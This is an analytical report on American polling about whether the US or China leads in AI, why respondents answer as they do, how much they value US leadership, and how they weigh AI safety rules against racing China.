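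Pew asks a similar question about the top economy, with fewer countries to choose from. Pew Research Center (2025) found the United States ahead of China by 54% to 33% in March 2020, tied with it at 43% in 2022, and ahead by 48% to 38% in both 2023 and 2025. Between those last two surveys, Republicans replaced Democrats as the party more likely to name the United States. *Negative Views of China Have Softened Slightly Among Americans* shows that the share of Republicans doing so rose from 46% to 58% after Trump returned to office, while the share of Democrats fell from 52% to 40%.

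These older answers suggest that people might name China as the leader in AI because of the news, a feeling of national decline, or dislike of whoever is president. People might also be thinking of robots and cars when they hear "AI," or they might be guessing.

### News of Chinese products

If Americans name China mainly because of news stories like the one about DeepSeek, they should have rated Chinese AI lower before January 2025.

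*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a January 2019 paper from the Center for the Governance of AI, describes an experiment in which each respondent compared either China's or the United States' AI research with that of other industrialized countries. Fifty-two percent of those asked about China rated its research above average or the best in the world, compared with 46% of those asked about the United States. Another study at the time put China's AI capability at about half of America's, so public opinion already differed from measured capability.

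More than seven years later, the ratings had barely changed. In YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a May 2026 survey of 1,068 adult citizens, 48% rated China's AI research above average or best, and 48% said the same of American research. The questions differed somewhat, so a change of a few points means little, but China's rating clearly did not rise sharply after DeepSeek.

News could still have had an effect. ChatGPT and other American products also came out between the two surveys and may have raised America's rating while DeepSeek raised China's. Only 42% of voters recognized DeepSeek's name in March 2026, but that is still a larger share than the 36% who put China ahead in June.

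A long-running story about China's rise fits the evidence better than any single product. The Center for the Governance of AI suggested in 2019 that media reports of China catching up might explain its results, and pointed to the investor Kai-Fu Lee's 2018 book *AI Superpowers* as an example. That is plausible, but the center did not test it, and no study seems to have measured how often Americans saw such stories about AI and whether those who saw more of them were more likely to name China.

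### A sense of American decline

Many Americans think the United States is losing power in general, and they may assume it is losing in AI too. YouGov surveyed 1,500 adults for the Carnegie Endowment from November 24 to December 1, 2025 (Chivvis, Wertheim and Schmitter-Emerson, 2026, *What Americans Think About American Power Today*). In that survey, 54% agreed that the United States was becoming less powerful and 28% disagreed. Nearly two-thirds thought China was at least as powerful as the United States.

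Women were more likely than men to think so (71% to 58%). They were also more likely, by 10 points, to name China in answer to Pew's question on AI. One would expect this if people's answers about AI came from a broader view of Chinese power.

In the Carnegie survey, 25% of adults under 30 said China had more power and influence than the United States, compared with 12% of those 65 and older. If views of overall power shape answers about AI, young adults should name China as the AI leader more often than older adults do. Pew has the data to check this but has not published an age breakdown for the AI question.

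A general feeling of decline doesn't explain the AI answers well, because on most other subjects more Americans name the United States than China. In May 2026, YouGov's respondents put the United States ahead on economic power by 36% to 27% and on military power by 54% to 13%, but they put China ahead on science by 33% to 29%. Voters surveyed by Rasmussen the same month were evenly divided on AI but put the United States far ahead on the economy and the military. On overall influence in the world, 57% of them named the United States and 12% named China (Napolitan News Service, 2026).

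In the Carnegie survey, Chivvis and colleagues found that 63% thought China had an advantage in technology and 42% thought it had one in the economy, while most thought it had not surpassed the United States militarily. The 63% may be somewhat too high, because asking where China has the advantage encourages people to pick something, but the ranking of subjects matches the other two polls. All three sampled people online and may not match Pew's sample, but that matters less here because each comparison is between answers from the same people.

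Americans who name China as the leader in AI seem to be influenced more by a belief that China is strong in technology than by a belief that America is failing at everything. The survey results do not show where the belief about China comes from. Chivvis and colleagues note that it is unclear whether Americans consider China inventive or just good at imitating.

The share of voters telling Rasmussen that the American economy was stronger than China's fell 11 points, but the drop is mostly an effect of the answer choices rather than a sign of decline. Rasmussen added "about equal" as an option in 2026, and the share naming China also fell, from 29% to 22%, so the American lead shrank by only 4 points.

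Americans have also become more pessimistic about their country's standing in science. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 5,111 adults from October 2025. In it, 47% said the United States was losing ground to other countries in scientific achievements, up from 39% two years earlier, and only 13% said it was gaining. This fits with pessimism about AI, but like Gallup's 2025 question on AI, it does not show whether people think China is ahead.

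### Dislike of the party in power

Partisanship can reverse people's opinions within weeks. In December 2020, 50% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats told pollsters working for Fortune (2021) that the economy was improving. In February 2021, a month after Joe Biden took office, 8% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats said so. The overall share stayed at about one in four because the two changes canceled out.

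Views on science shifted in the same way, but more slowly. In 2023, under Biden, Republicans were 7 points more likely than Democrats to say the United States was losing ground in science. By October 2025, under Trump, 65% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans said this.

Besides dislike of Trump, another possible reason for the Democrats' change is his administration's treatment of science. Physics Today's *Republicans and Democrats disagree on direction of US science* (2026) points out that the administration had cut research grants and laid off federal scientists that year. Democrats would probably have disliked those decisions under any president.

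Party loyalty does not seem to have decided people's answers on AI. In June 2026, 30% of Republicans told Pew Research Center that China was leading and only 17% said the United States was, though the Republican president had been saying for months that the United States was leading "by a lot."

The party gap on AI is also small compared with the gaps on some other questions. The table shows the share of each party that gave a certain answer to each question while Trump was president. The satisfaction figures are from a Gallup poll reported in Axios' *Your confidence in America says more about your feelings on Trump* (2025). The superpower figures are from Pew Research Center's *Which countries do Americans consider global ‘superpowers,’ and how many are there?* (2026), for which Pew asked 1,765 adults to name superpowers without giving them a list.

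| Answer | Interviews | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the way things are going in the US | May 2025 | 4% | 79% | 75 |
| US is losing ground in science | October 2025 | 65% | 32% | 33 |
| China has an advantage in technology | November–December 2025 | 74% | 52% | 22 |
| China is more advanced in AI | June 2026 | 43% | 30% | 13 |
| China is the leading economic power | Spring 2025 | 43% | 32% | 11 |
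| China is a superpower | March 2026 | 49% | 42% | 7 |

The gap is widest when people judge how their own country is doing, which is similar to judging the president, and narrower when they judge China.

Party loyalty could have made Democrats too favorable to China, Republicans too favorable to the United States, or both. If it affected only Democrats, they would otherwise have answered as Republicans did, and China would have led by about 13 points instead of 24. If it moved both parties by the same amount in opposite directions, the unbiased result would be halfway between China's 13-point lead among Republicans and its 34-point lead among Democrats. That is 23.5 points, almost the same as the actual result. In both cases, China would still have been ahead without party loyalty.

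The party in the White House helps explain why China's lead is so much larger among Democrats. A poll taken under a Democratic president could test this. If the explanation is right, Democrats should be more likely to name the United States than they are now, and Republicans less likely. The survey behind the January 2019 report cannot serve as a comparison, because Trump was president then too.

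Republicans may name China partly because politicians in both parties have warned about Chinese AI. Those who trust Trump hear him say that the United States is far ahead, but they also hear his officials say that China could take the lead. Nobody has tested which message people remember.

### What people count as AI

China has more than half of the world's new industrial robots, and its electric cars are well known. People who count such machines as AI have a better reason to name China than people thinking only of chatbots. Pew Research Center (2026) did not define AI, so respondents could have used the term in either sense.

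Associating AI with robots probably cannot explain the result by itself. Only about one in ten adults thought first of robots or science fiction in Pew's February survey. Even if such people had made up a tenth of the June sample and all named China, they would have accounted for only 10 of China's 36 percentage points. The remaining 26 would still be more than twice the share that named the United States.

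That calculation has a weakness, because people can count more things as AI than the first one that comes to mind. Someone who thinks first of ChatGPT may also include driverless taxis or facial recognition cameras.

Many Americans associate Chinese AI with surveillance when a pollster mentions it. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, had YouGov ask 1,000 people in early May how much various aspects of China's progress in AI concerned them. Among baby boomers, those concerned outnumbered those unconcerned by 76 percentage points on surveillance, 83 on hacking and 54 on manufacturing. But respondents were rating a list, so their answers do not show what they would have thought of on their own. They could also worry about Chinese surveillance without thinking it more advanced than American surveillance.

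Chatbot users and non-users were equally likely to name China, at 36%. This is weak evidence against the explanation that people name China because they have a broad idea of AI. Chatbot users have at least one clear example of AI in mind, usually an American product, so if the explanation were right, one might expect them to name China less often than non-users. The evidence is weak because a person can use ChatGPT daily and still think of AI as including robots.

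Asking about research may give a different result. When YouGov asked people to rate AI research in May, 12% called America's the best in the world and 6% called China's the best. That wording is less likely to make people think of factories and cars. But YouGov also used a different type of panel and asked for separate ratings, and either could explain the difference. This explanation remains untested until a pollster asks people what they had in mind when they answered.

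### Guessing

Many Americans know little about China or its AI. In YouGov's survey, 30% were not sure how China's AI research compared with the average, and 41% had no opinion of Xi Jinping, China's president. Only 63% selected China when asked which countries on a list had nuclear weapons. Some who didn't select China were probably answering carelessly, since only 73% selected the United States.

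Random guessing could not have put China ahead, because people who guess at random name each country about equally often. In Pew's survey, 36% of respondents named China and 12% named the United States, so at most about 24% can have guessed at random, half of them naming each country. Without them, China's share would fall to 24% and America's to zero, which leaves the 24-point gap unchanged.

Guesses can produce a gap only if they lean in one direction. They could lean toward China if people who know little about AI models rely on a general belief in Chinese technological strength, based on things like Chinese electronics or headlines about China's rise.

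Pew's results for chatbot users partly fit this idea. Among people who named a country, non-users chose China more often than users did. But equal shares of all users and all non-users named China. If naming China were mainly a mistake that people stop making once they know more about AI, the share should be smaller among users.

People do not learn which country has the best models by using a chatbot, so chatbot use is a poor measure of knowledge. A few factual questions would be better, such as which country DeepSeek comes from or whether China can buy the most advanced American chips. Pew has not published any such questions from this survey.

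Earlier questions may also have influenced people who answered from a general impression. Voters in Rasmussen's survey compared the two countries' economies before AI and their militaries after it, so the military question cannot have helped the United States on AI. The survey began with questions about China as an enemy and a possible invasion of Taiwan, which may have made China seem more powerful.

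### How well the explanations fit together

Two explanations together fit the surveys best. Many Americans believe that China is strong in technology, and people who know little about AI models probably rely on that belief when a pollster asks about AI. Party loyalty then widens China's lead in the poll among Democrats and narrows it among Republicans. This would explain why China does better on AI than on military power, why Republicans also name China more often than they name the United States, and why ratings of China's AI research were already high in January 2019.

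None of the surveys shows that any of this causes people to name China. Most of the comparisons are between different samples. For example, nobody knows how the 54% who told YouGov that America was becoming less powerful would have answered Pew's question on AI, because Pew surveyed different people.

Pew could fill part of this gap without another survey. It drew its samples for the surveys on science, superpowers and AI from the same standing panel, so some people probably took more than one. Pew could check whether those who said in October that the United States was losing ground in science were more likely to name China in June. If they weren't, a general sense of decline would look much less important. Checking this separately among Democrats and Republicans would keep party loyalty from producing a false connection.

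Even a strong connection could run the other way, because someone who thinks China is winning in AI might conclude that America is in decline. An experiment could separate cause from effect. Before the question on AI, a pollster could tell a random third of respondents that the best Chinese models were about six months behind the best American ones, give another third a definition of AI limited to models like ChatGPT, and tell the rest nothing. If the first group named China less often than the third, lack of information would be one cause of the belief. If the second group named China less often than the third, the broad meaning of "AI" would be part of the cause. In 2019, the Center for the Governance of AI called for research on the effect of factual information.

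## How much Americans want the US to lead, and at what cost

Right after asking whether China or the United States leads in AI, Pew asked Americans how important it was for the United States to be "the world's leader" in developing it. According to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), 22% answered "extremely important", 21% "very important", 34% "somewhat important", 13% "not too important" and 9% "not at all important".

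Pew's main figure of 43% combines the first two answers. Adding "somewhat important" raises it to 77%. The question had no "not sure" option, so some people who chose "somewhat important" may have had no real opinion.

Pew Research Center published these results by group:

| Group | Extremely or very important | Somewhat important | Not too or not at all important |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 43% | 34% | 22% |
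| Men | 50% | 31% | 18% |
| Women | 36% | 36% | 25% |
| Ages 18–29 | 26% | 37% | 36% |
| Ages 30–49 | 37% | 35% | 25% |
| Ages 50–64 | 51% | 33% | 16% |
| Ages 65 and over | 56% | 30% | 11% |
| No bachelor's degree | 39% | 35% | 24% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 50% | 31% | 18% |
| Republicans | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Democrats | 34% | 35% | 29% |

Most Republicans (86%) and Democrats (69%) consider American leadership at least somewhat important, so the parties differ mostly in how strongly they feel. Pew's article says that 54% of Republicans consider it "important", but that figure leaves out those who answered "somewhat".

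College graduates were 11 points more likely than other adults to call American leadership in AI extremely or very important. Party cannot explain this gap, because graduates lean Democratic, which should make them less interested in American leadership.

Women and Democrats, who were more likely than men and Republicans to name China as the AI leader, also cared less about the US leading. People who badly want their country to win may be reluctant to believe it is losing. Or both answers may depend on how people feel about the country under Trump. Pew asked the same people both questions, so it could check whether individuals who named China cared more or less about the US leading, but it has published only the group results.

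### The gap between young and old

Adults under 30 were the only group in the table more likely to call American leadership unimportant (36%) than extremely or very important (26%). Among those 65 and over, 56% called it extremely or very important.

Young adults have also become more worried about AI. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports from the same June interviews that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 39% in 2024 and 31% in 2021. This concern may be why they don't want the United States to lead in AI.

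The other age groups make that conclusion doubtful. People 65 and over were at least as concerned (59%), and only 4% were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of young adults. Yet they were the most eager for the United States to lead. Fear of job losses is no better an explanation. Americans in their 30s and 40s expected AI to reduce the number of jobs about as often as those aged 50 to 64 (74% and 72%), but were 14 percentage points less likely to call American leadership extremely or very important.

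Concern about AI may still affect young adults differently from older ones. Someone at the start of a career may see little to gain from an American lead, while a retired person with the same worries may think mainly of national security. Pew could test this by comparing concerned and unconcerned people within each age group.

### Why 43% and 79% can describe the same opinions

Other pollsters reported much higher figures. In the 2025 Gallup survey described by Vigers and Lall, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI technology than other countries. The research institute RAND interviewed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025, and 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more on a 0-to-10 scale. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concludes that the public gave "a resounding yes" to the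 idea that the country must win.

Most of the difference comes from where each pollster draws the line. Gallup's 79% is close to the 77% in Pew's survey who chose at least "somewhat important". RAND published the share giving each score, so its results can be cut in several places:

| Scores counted as "important" | Share of RAND's respondents |
|---|---|
| 10 only | 37% |
| 9 or 10 | 45% |
| 8 or more | 57% |
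| 6 or more | 72% |
| 5 or more | 85% |

Counting only scores of 9 and 10 gives almost exactly Pew's 43%. Nobody knows what score people who answered "very important" would have given, so the match may be partly luck. Even so, the difference between 72% in 2025 and 43% in 2026 doesn't show that Americans lost interest.

(RAND's own table is easy to misread. It numbers the scores from 1 to 11 although the scale ran from 0 to 10, so the row labeled "10" contains the 9s.)

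RAND's "resounding yes" is also too strong because the same people considered safety oversight important too. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 48% gave a 10 to the importance of having a responsible body monitor the most capable AI systems for safety, and 78% gave it at least a 6. Both figures are higher than those for American leadership. Since 28% rated leadership below 6 and 22% rated oversight below 6, at least half of all respondents must have considered both important.

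### Familiarity with AI and worry about China

RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader in AI. The ratings were distributed almost the same way as those for American leadership, with 38% choosing 10 and 72% choosing at least 6. But individuals did not always give the two questions similar ratings. The correlation between them was 0.56, so one rating accounts for only about 31% of the variance in the other (0.56² ≈ 0.31).

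People who said they were more familiar with AI applications, such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars, rated American leadership as more important, even after RAND adjusted for sex, education and age. Familiarity made little difference to how much people worried about China. RAND interprets this to mean that many people want the United States to lead because they see opportunities in the technology, while worry about China comes from a broader sense of rivalry.

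That interpretation is reasonable, but RAND's list of controls does not include party, and respondents rated their own familiarity with AI. People who are enthusiastic about AI may call themselves familiar with it, in which case enthusiasm would explain the result just as well as knowledge.

The two attitudes were also linked to different views about who should run advanced AI. Respondents chose whom they would trust most from a list that included the US government, private firms and partnerships between countries. Sargent and colleagues estimated how each attitude changed the odds of choosing an option rather than "none of the above". Each extra point of worry about China multiplied the odds of choosing the US government by e^0.135 ≈ 1.14. The odds for a person with the greatest worry (10) were e^1.35 ≈ 3.9 times the odds for a person with no worry (0).

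Worry about China had no measurable effect on the odds of choosing "no oversight necessary". The people most afraid of Chinese leadership wanted Americans in charge, but there is no sign that they wanted fewer rules. But probably few respondents chose that option, so a modest effect would be hard to detect.

### The race argument and the replies to it

Some politicians go beyond wanting the United States to lead and make the race argument, that the country should develop AI faster, or regulate it less, because China would otherwise win.

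Politicians in both parties want the US to win the AI race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), an article critical of the race argument, quotes two senators at a May 2025 hearing. Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". At the same hearing, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". In January 2025, President Biden had warned of new threats from AI without safeguards while insisting that America, not China, must lead.

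The conclusion that rules endanger the lead is more disputed. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that Trump, Cruz and David Sacks, the White House's former top AI adviser, have all reached it.

Their case is most convincing if the lead is short and the rules bind only one side. The best Chinese models were about six months behind in June. A US law cannot slow Chinese labs, so if it slowed American ones, Americans would still face powerful AI, built by a Chinese company under its own government's rules. An opinion article in the Washington Times made this point to young graduates who distrust AI, arguing that slowing American innovation would not keep AI out of the job market and would leave them with "AI systems shaped elsewhere".

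How much a rule would shrink the US lead depends on what kind of delay it causes. Suppose the government reviewed each new model for two months before release. If nothing else changed, the six-month lead would fall to four months and stay there, because every model would be delayed by the same two months. A rule that made American progress 10% slower would shrink the lead by 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 months every year, so the lead would disappear after five years.

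Both calculations assume that China would continue at its current speed. If Chinese companies rely partly on distilling American models, slower American progress would also slow them. And a company may keep working on its next model while the government reviews the last one, in which case the review would delay the company by less than two months.

One criticism of the race argument is that it could help cause a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the United States and China both have a vital interest in avoiding a race to build superintelligence. China may not be racing now, but it could feel compelled to if Americans keep describing the competition as a race.

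Other critics doubt the motives behind the argument. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says that people in Washington can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. The article accepts that some proponents are sincere, but says that others want government contracts or looser regulation. Those interests are a good reason to check their claims, though the claims may still be correct.

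The conservative Heritage Foundation's *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* shares the goal of beating China but argues that America needs rules that earn people's trust, because it has to persuade them to adopt AI, while China can force them to. It cites research by the consulting firm KPMG in which three in four people said that assurances such as adequate regulation would make them more willing to trust AI.

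This reply is more convincing about the use of AI than about its development. Rules that persuade a hospital to buy an AI system do not by themselves improve the best American model. People also use AI they distrust, as many non-Americans do with American chatbots, so rules may increase use less than the KPMG answers suggest.

The two sides disagree mainly about two factual questions: how much a particular rule would slow American companies, and how China would respond. Polls can't answer either one, but they can show whether Americans would accept the consequences of such a rule if the race argument is right.

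### Safety rules against speed

Support for more regulation is high when pollsters don't mention a cost. In its 2026 polling, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. Even among Republicans, 53% said "too little".

In 2025, Gallup asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI capabilities developed more slowly, and developing AI capabilities as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans, and 9% chose speed.

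Many of these people also wanted the United States to be ahead. At least 79% of Gallup's respondents called a more advanced American AI important, and 80% chose the rules, so at least 59% wanted both. Vigers and Lall point out that Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep. Its question also did not mention China, and the United States could go more slowly without losing.

Change Research asked about the trade-off more directly in a survey of 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026. Swartz, who works for the company, reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the country might give up its lead in AI to China. More Republicans favored the rules than opposed them, but by a smaller margin than other voters. The text of Swartz's article doesn't give the percentages or the exact wording of the question, so we can't tell from it how much lower support was than Gallup's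 80%.

Several other polls have set caution or rules against speed, and they give both percentages:

- The Fox News poll reported by Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, contrasted a careful approach that manages risks with rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.
- Narrative Strategies asked 1,033 registered voters whether the country should move carefully to manage AI's risks or quickly to lead the world and secure its benefits.
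- AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) covers 1,007 likely voters interviewed on June 10 and 11. They chose between government safety reviews and a focus on helping American companies develop AI quickly.
- Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters in March which was the bigger risk, limited regulation of AI companies or strict regulation that might let countries like China become the world leader.

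| Poll | Rules or caution | Speed or lighter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup) | 80% | 9% |
| Balara (Fox News) | About 80% | About 20% |
| AI Policy Institute | 69% | 19% |
| Narrative Strategies | 68% | 25% |
| Napolitan News Service | 43% | 33% |

Caution led in every poll, but its lead ranged from 10 points to 71. The Fox News question mentioned China, and respondents still favored caution by about four to one, so mentioning China does not explain the range. The smallest lead came from the only question in the table that presented Chinese leadership as a possible result of regulation. That question also used the phrase "strict government regulations", which sounds less attractive than "a careful approach". The polls can't show which of these two differences mattered more.

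Even the 10-point lead is about twice the margin of error on the gap, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The AI Policy Institute is an advocacy group that favors regulation, and its wording may have pushed answers toward its position. Before this question, respondents read that some leaders wanted to help companies stay ahead of foreign competitors, and then that officials had become worried about national security, so the case for reviews came last. In *The AI Safety Majority*, the institute reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings, so anyone quoting a single figure from the poll should include the question.

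In the same poll, support for a temporary ban on building more powerful AI depended on the alternative. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When it was mandatory safety measures, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the safety measures. So most people who chose the ban over no regulation preferred safety measures to stopping development.

The argument for racing China on AI is strongest among Trump's most committed supporters. Politico reported in May 2026 that among Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement, 42% favored making AI safe and 42% favored developing it as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Among his other voters, 54% preferred safe and well-regulated AI even if China developed it faster. Only 13% of all Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI.

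Dean Ball, lead author of the White House's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters mostly did not accept the idea that no regulation would be best. He also thought Americans wanted something moderate and did not want to shut down AI development, which is consistent with the answers about a ban.

Many Americans want to keep the lead by slowing China rather than loosening rules at home. In March 2025, Change Research found majority support for slowing China's AI development. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 64% supported limits on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries, and 16% opposed them. Among respondents, 71% cared more about keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% cared more about giving AI developers freedom to innovate. An official could fairly cite that answer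 as support for competing with China, but not for deregulation.

### Attempts to change people's minds

The polls above show what people choose when they read one version of a question, while an experiment can test whether the race argument changes their choice.

The Center for the Governance of AI ran such an experiment in a 2018 survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. All respondents first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three versions of a short news article. In the first, a national security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. In the second, Elon Musk warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

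Respondents then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. They also said how much they agreed that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both statements. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so a person's support for investment barely predicted their support for cooperation.

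Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, lowering agreement with the investment statement by 27%, according to the center. The official's call to stay ahead of China changed little, perhaps because everyone, including people who read no article, had already read about the arms race. The experiment therefore tested whether more of the race argument changes opinions, not whether the argument works at all. Its questions were also about military AI, not safety rules for companies.

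The conservative America's New Majority Project (2024) asked a question closer to the current dispute, whether people preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible or policies that limit its development. The share choosing speed rose to 33% after respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. The project calls this "a 14% increase", probably meaning percentage points, which would put the initial share at about 19%.

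Gallup found a similar shift on weapons. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39% of respondents to the 2025 survey supported American development of autonomous weapons that use AI, while 48% opposed it. If other countries developed them first, 53% would support it and 32% would oppose it.

Support rose by 14 points in both cases. The prospect of a rival going first turned minority support for weapons into a majority, but two-thirds still did not choose speed for AI development in general. Neither test had a control group that answered twice without hearing about rivals, so some of the change may have come from repeating the question or from respondents guessing what the pollster wanted to hear.

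The race argument may have had a milder effect in a poll by the AI Policy Institute. Respondents read opponents' case that international safety standards could slow the United States down while adversaries like China carried on without restrictions. Fifty-five percent supported the standards and 26% opposed them. Support was higher, at 71% to 13%, for a bill requiring safety tests, where the opponents' case did not mention China. But some people may have opposed the standards because they dislike giving foreign governments a say, which was also part of the case against them.

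That dislike would not be surprising, since 74% of respondents in the 2024 survey by America's New Majority Project did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international limits on AI development. This is a problem for people who answer the race argument by proposing a treaty, because the public would want a way to check that China was complying.

The most careful recent conjoint experiment leaves China out. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 Americans. Respondents chose between two invented proposals. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, gave authority to either governments or companies, and worked at either the national or the international level. These features varied randomly and independently, so the researchers could measure how much each one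 affected the choice.

Across all seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44% of the time. This 12-point difference was about four times as large as the effect of either other feature. Americans were among those who favored safety most strongly. They also preferred government to company authority, but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

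The 56% isn't directly comparable to Gallup's 80%, because people in a conjoint experiment sometimes choose between two proposals with the same aim, or accept an aim they like less to get other features they prefer. The average also includes China, where the preference for safety was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.072). This gives the race argument a little support, since it suggests that Chinese leaders may face less public pressure for caution. But surveys in China are hard to interpret, and Lundgren and Tallberg did not tell respondents that safety rules might let another country take the lead.

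How opponents answer the race argument also seems to matter. *Views of AI and Data Centers*, from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, tested two replies to the claim that more data centers would create jobs and keep the country competitive with China. The reply that companies should build them while protecting consumers and the environment and paying their fair share scored a net +44, compared with +4 for the reply that the country should slow or stop construction. The question about a ban showed a similar preference for conditions over a halt.

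There seems to be no published experiment in which, in 2026, a random half of respondents read the race argument, the other half read nothing, and everyone then answered a question about the same safety rule. Without one, the size of the argument's effect on support for regulation is uncertain.

### Choices that cost something

Choosing safety over speed in a survey does not make a respondent lose a job, pay higher prices or live with the results of Chinese leadership. Calling American leadership "extremely important" also requires no sacrifice, so both sets of answers probably overstate what people would give up.

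The harm from falling behind China may also seem remote to Americans, since 62% of respondents to the Carnegie Endowment's survey expected their lives to be no worse if China overtook the United States in power. They might see it differently if China did something alarming with AI.

Americans' use of Chinese products suggests that their worry about China has limits. RAND notes that a third of American adults use TikTok despite years of national security warnings, and that DeepSeek's chatbot topped the download charts in early 2025. Two months later, 72% of RAND's respondents rated their concern about Chinese leadership in AI at 6 or more. The people who downloaded the app may not have been the ones who were worried, but concern was so common that the two groups probably overlapped.

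Votes on data centers are a better test, because voters have to live with the outcome. AI companies need data centers to train and run their models, and supporters of new ones often mention competition with China. Change Research (2026) found that fewer than four in ten voters supported building data centers nationally in April 2026. CNBC counted 41 local measures to restrict construction on ballots in ten states on November 3, and nearly all the results went against the data centers. The news site Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

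These voters gave up benefits such as construction work and tax revenue. But they were deciding about their own towns, where opponents talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Someone could vote against a nearby data center and still want one built elsewhere in the country. Blocking one data center also has little effect on the national lead, so even a voter who believed the US needs data centers to compete with China could vote no without expecting China to benefit. Measures are also more likely to reach the ballot in places where many people already object.

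The AI Policy Institute's poll suggests that some of this opposition depends on the conditions attached to new data centers. In the poll, 57% wanted to keep them out of their community when the alternative was allowing them with no regulation of AI. Only 38% wanted to keep them out, and 47% would allow them, when the alternative included safety requirements and job protections.

The November votes therefore show only that the prospect of losing to China did not outweigh local drawbacks in the places that voted. They don't show that Americans would accept higher prices or slower medical progress in exchange for safety rules, because no ballot offered that choice.
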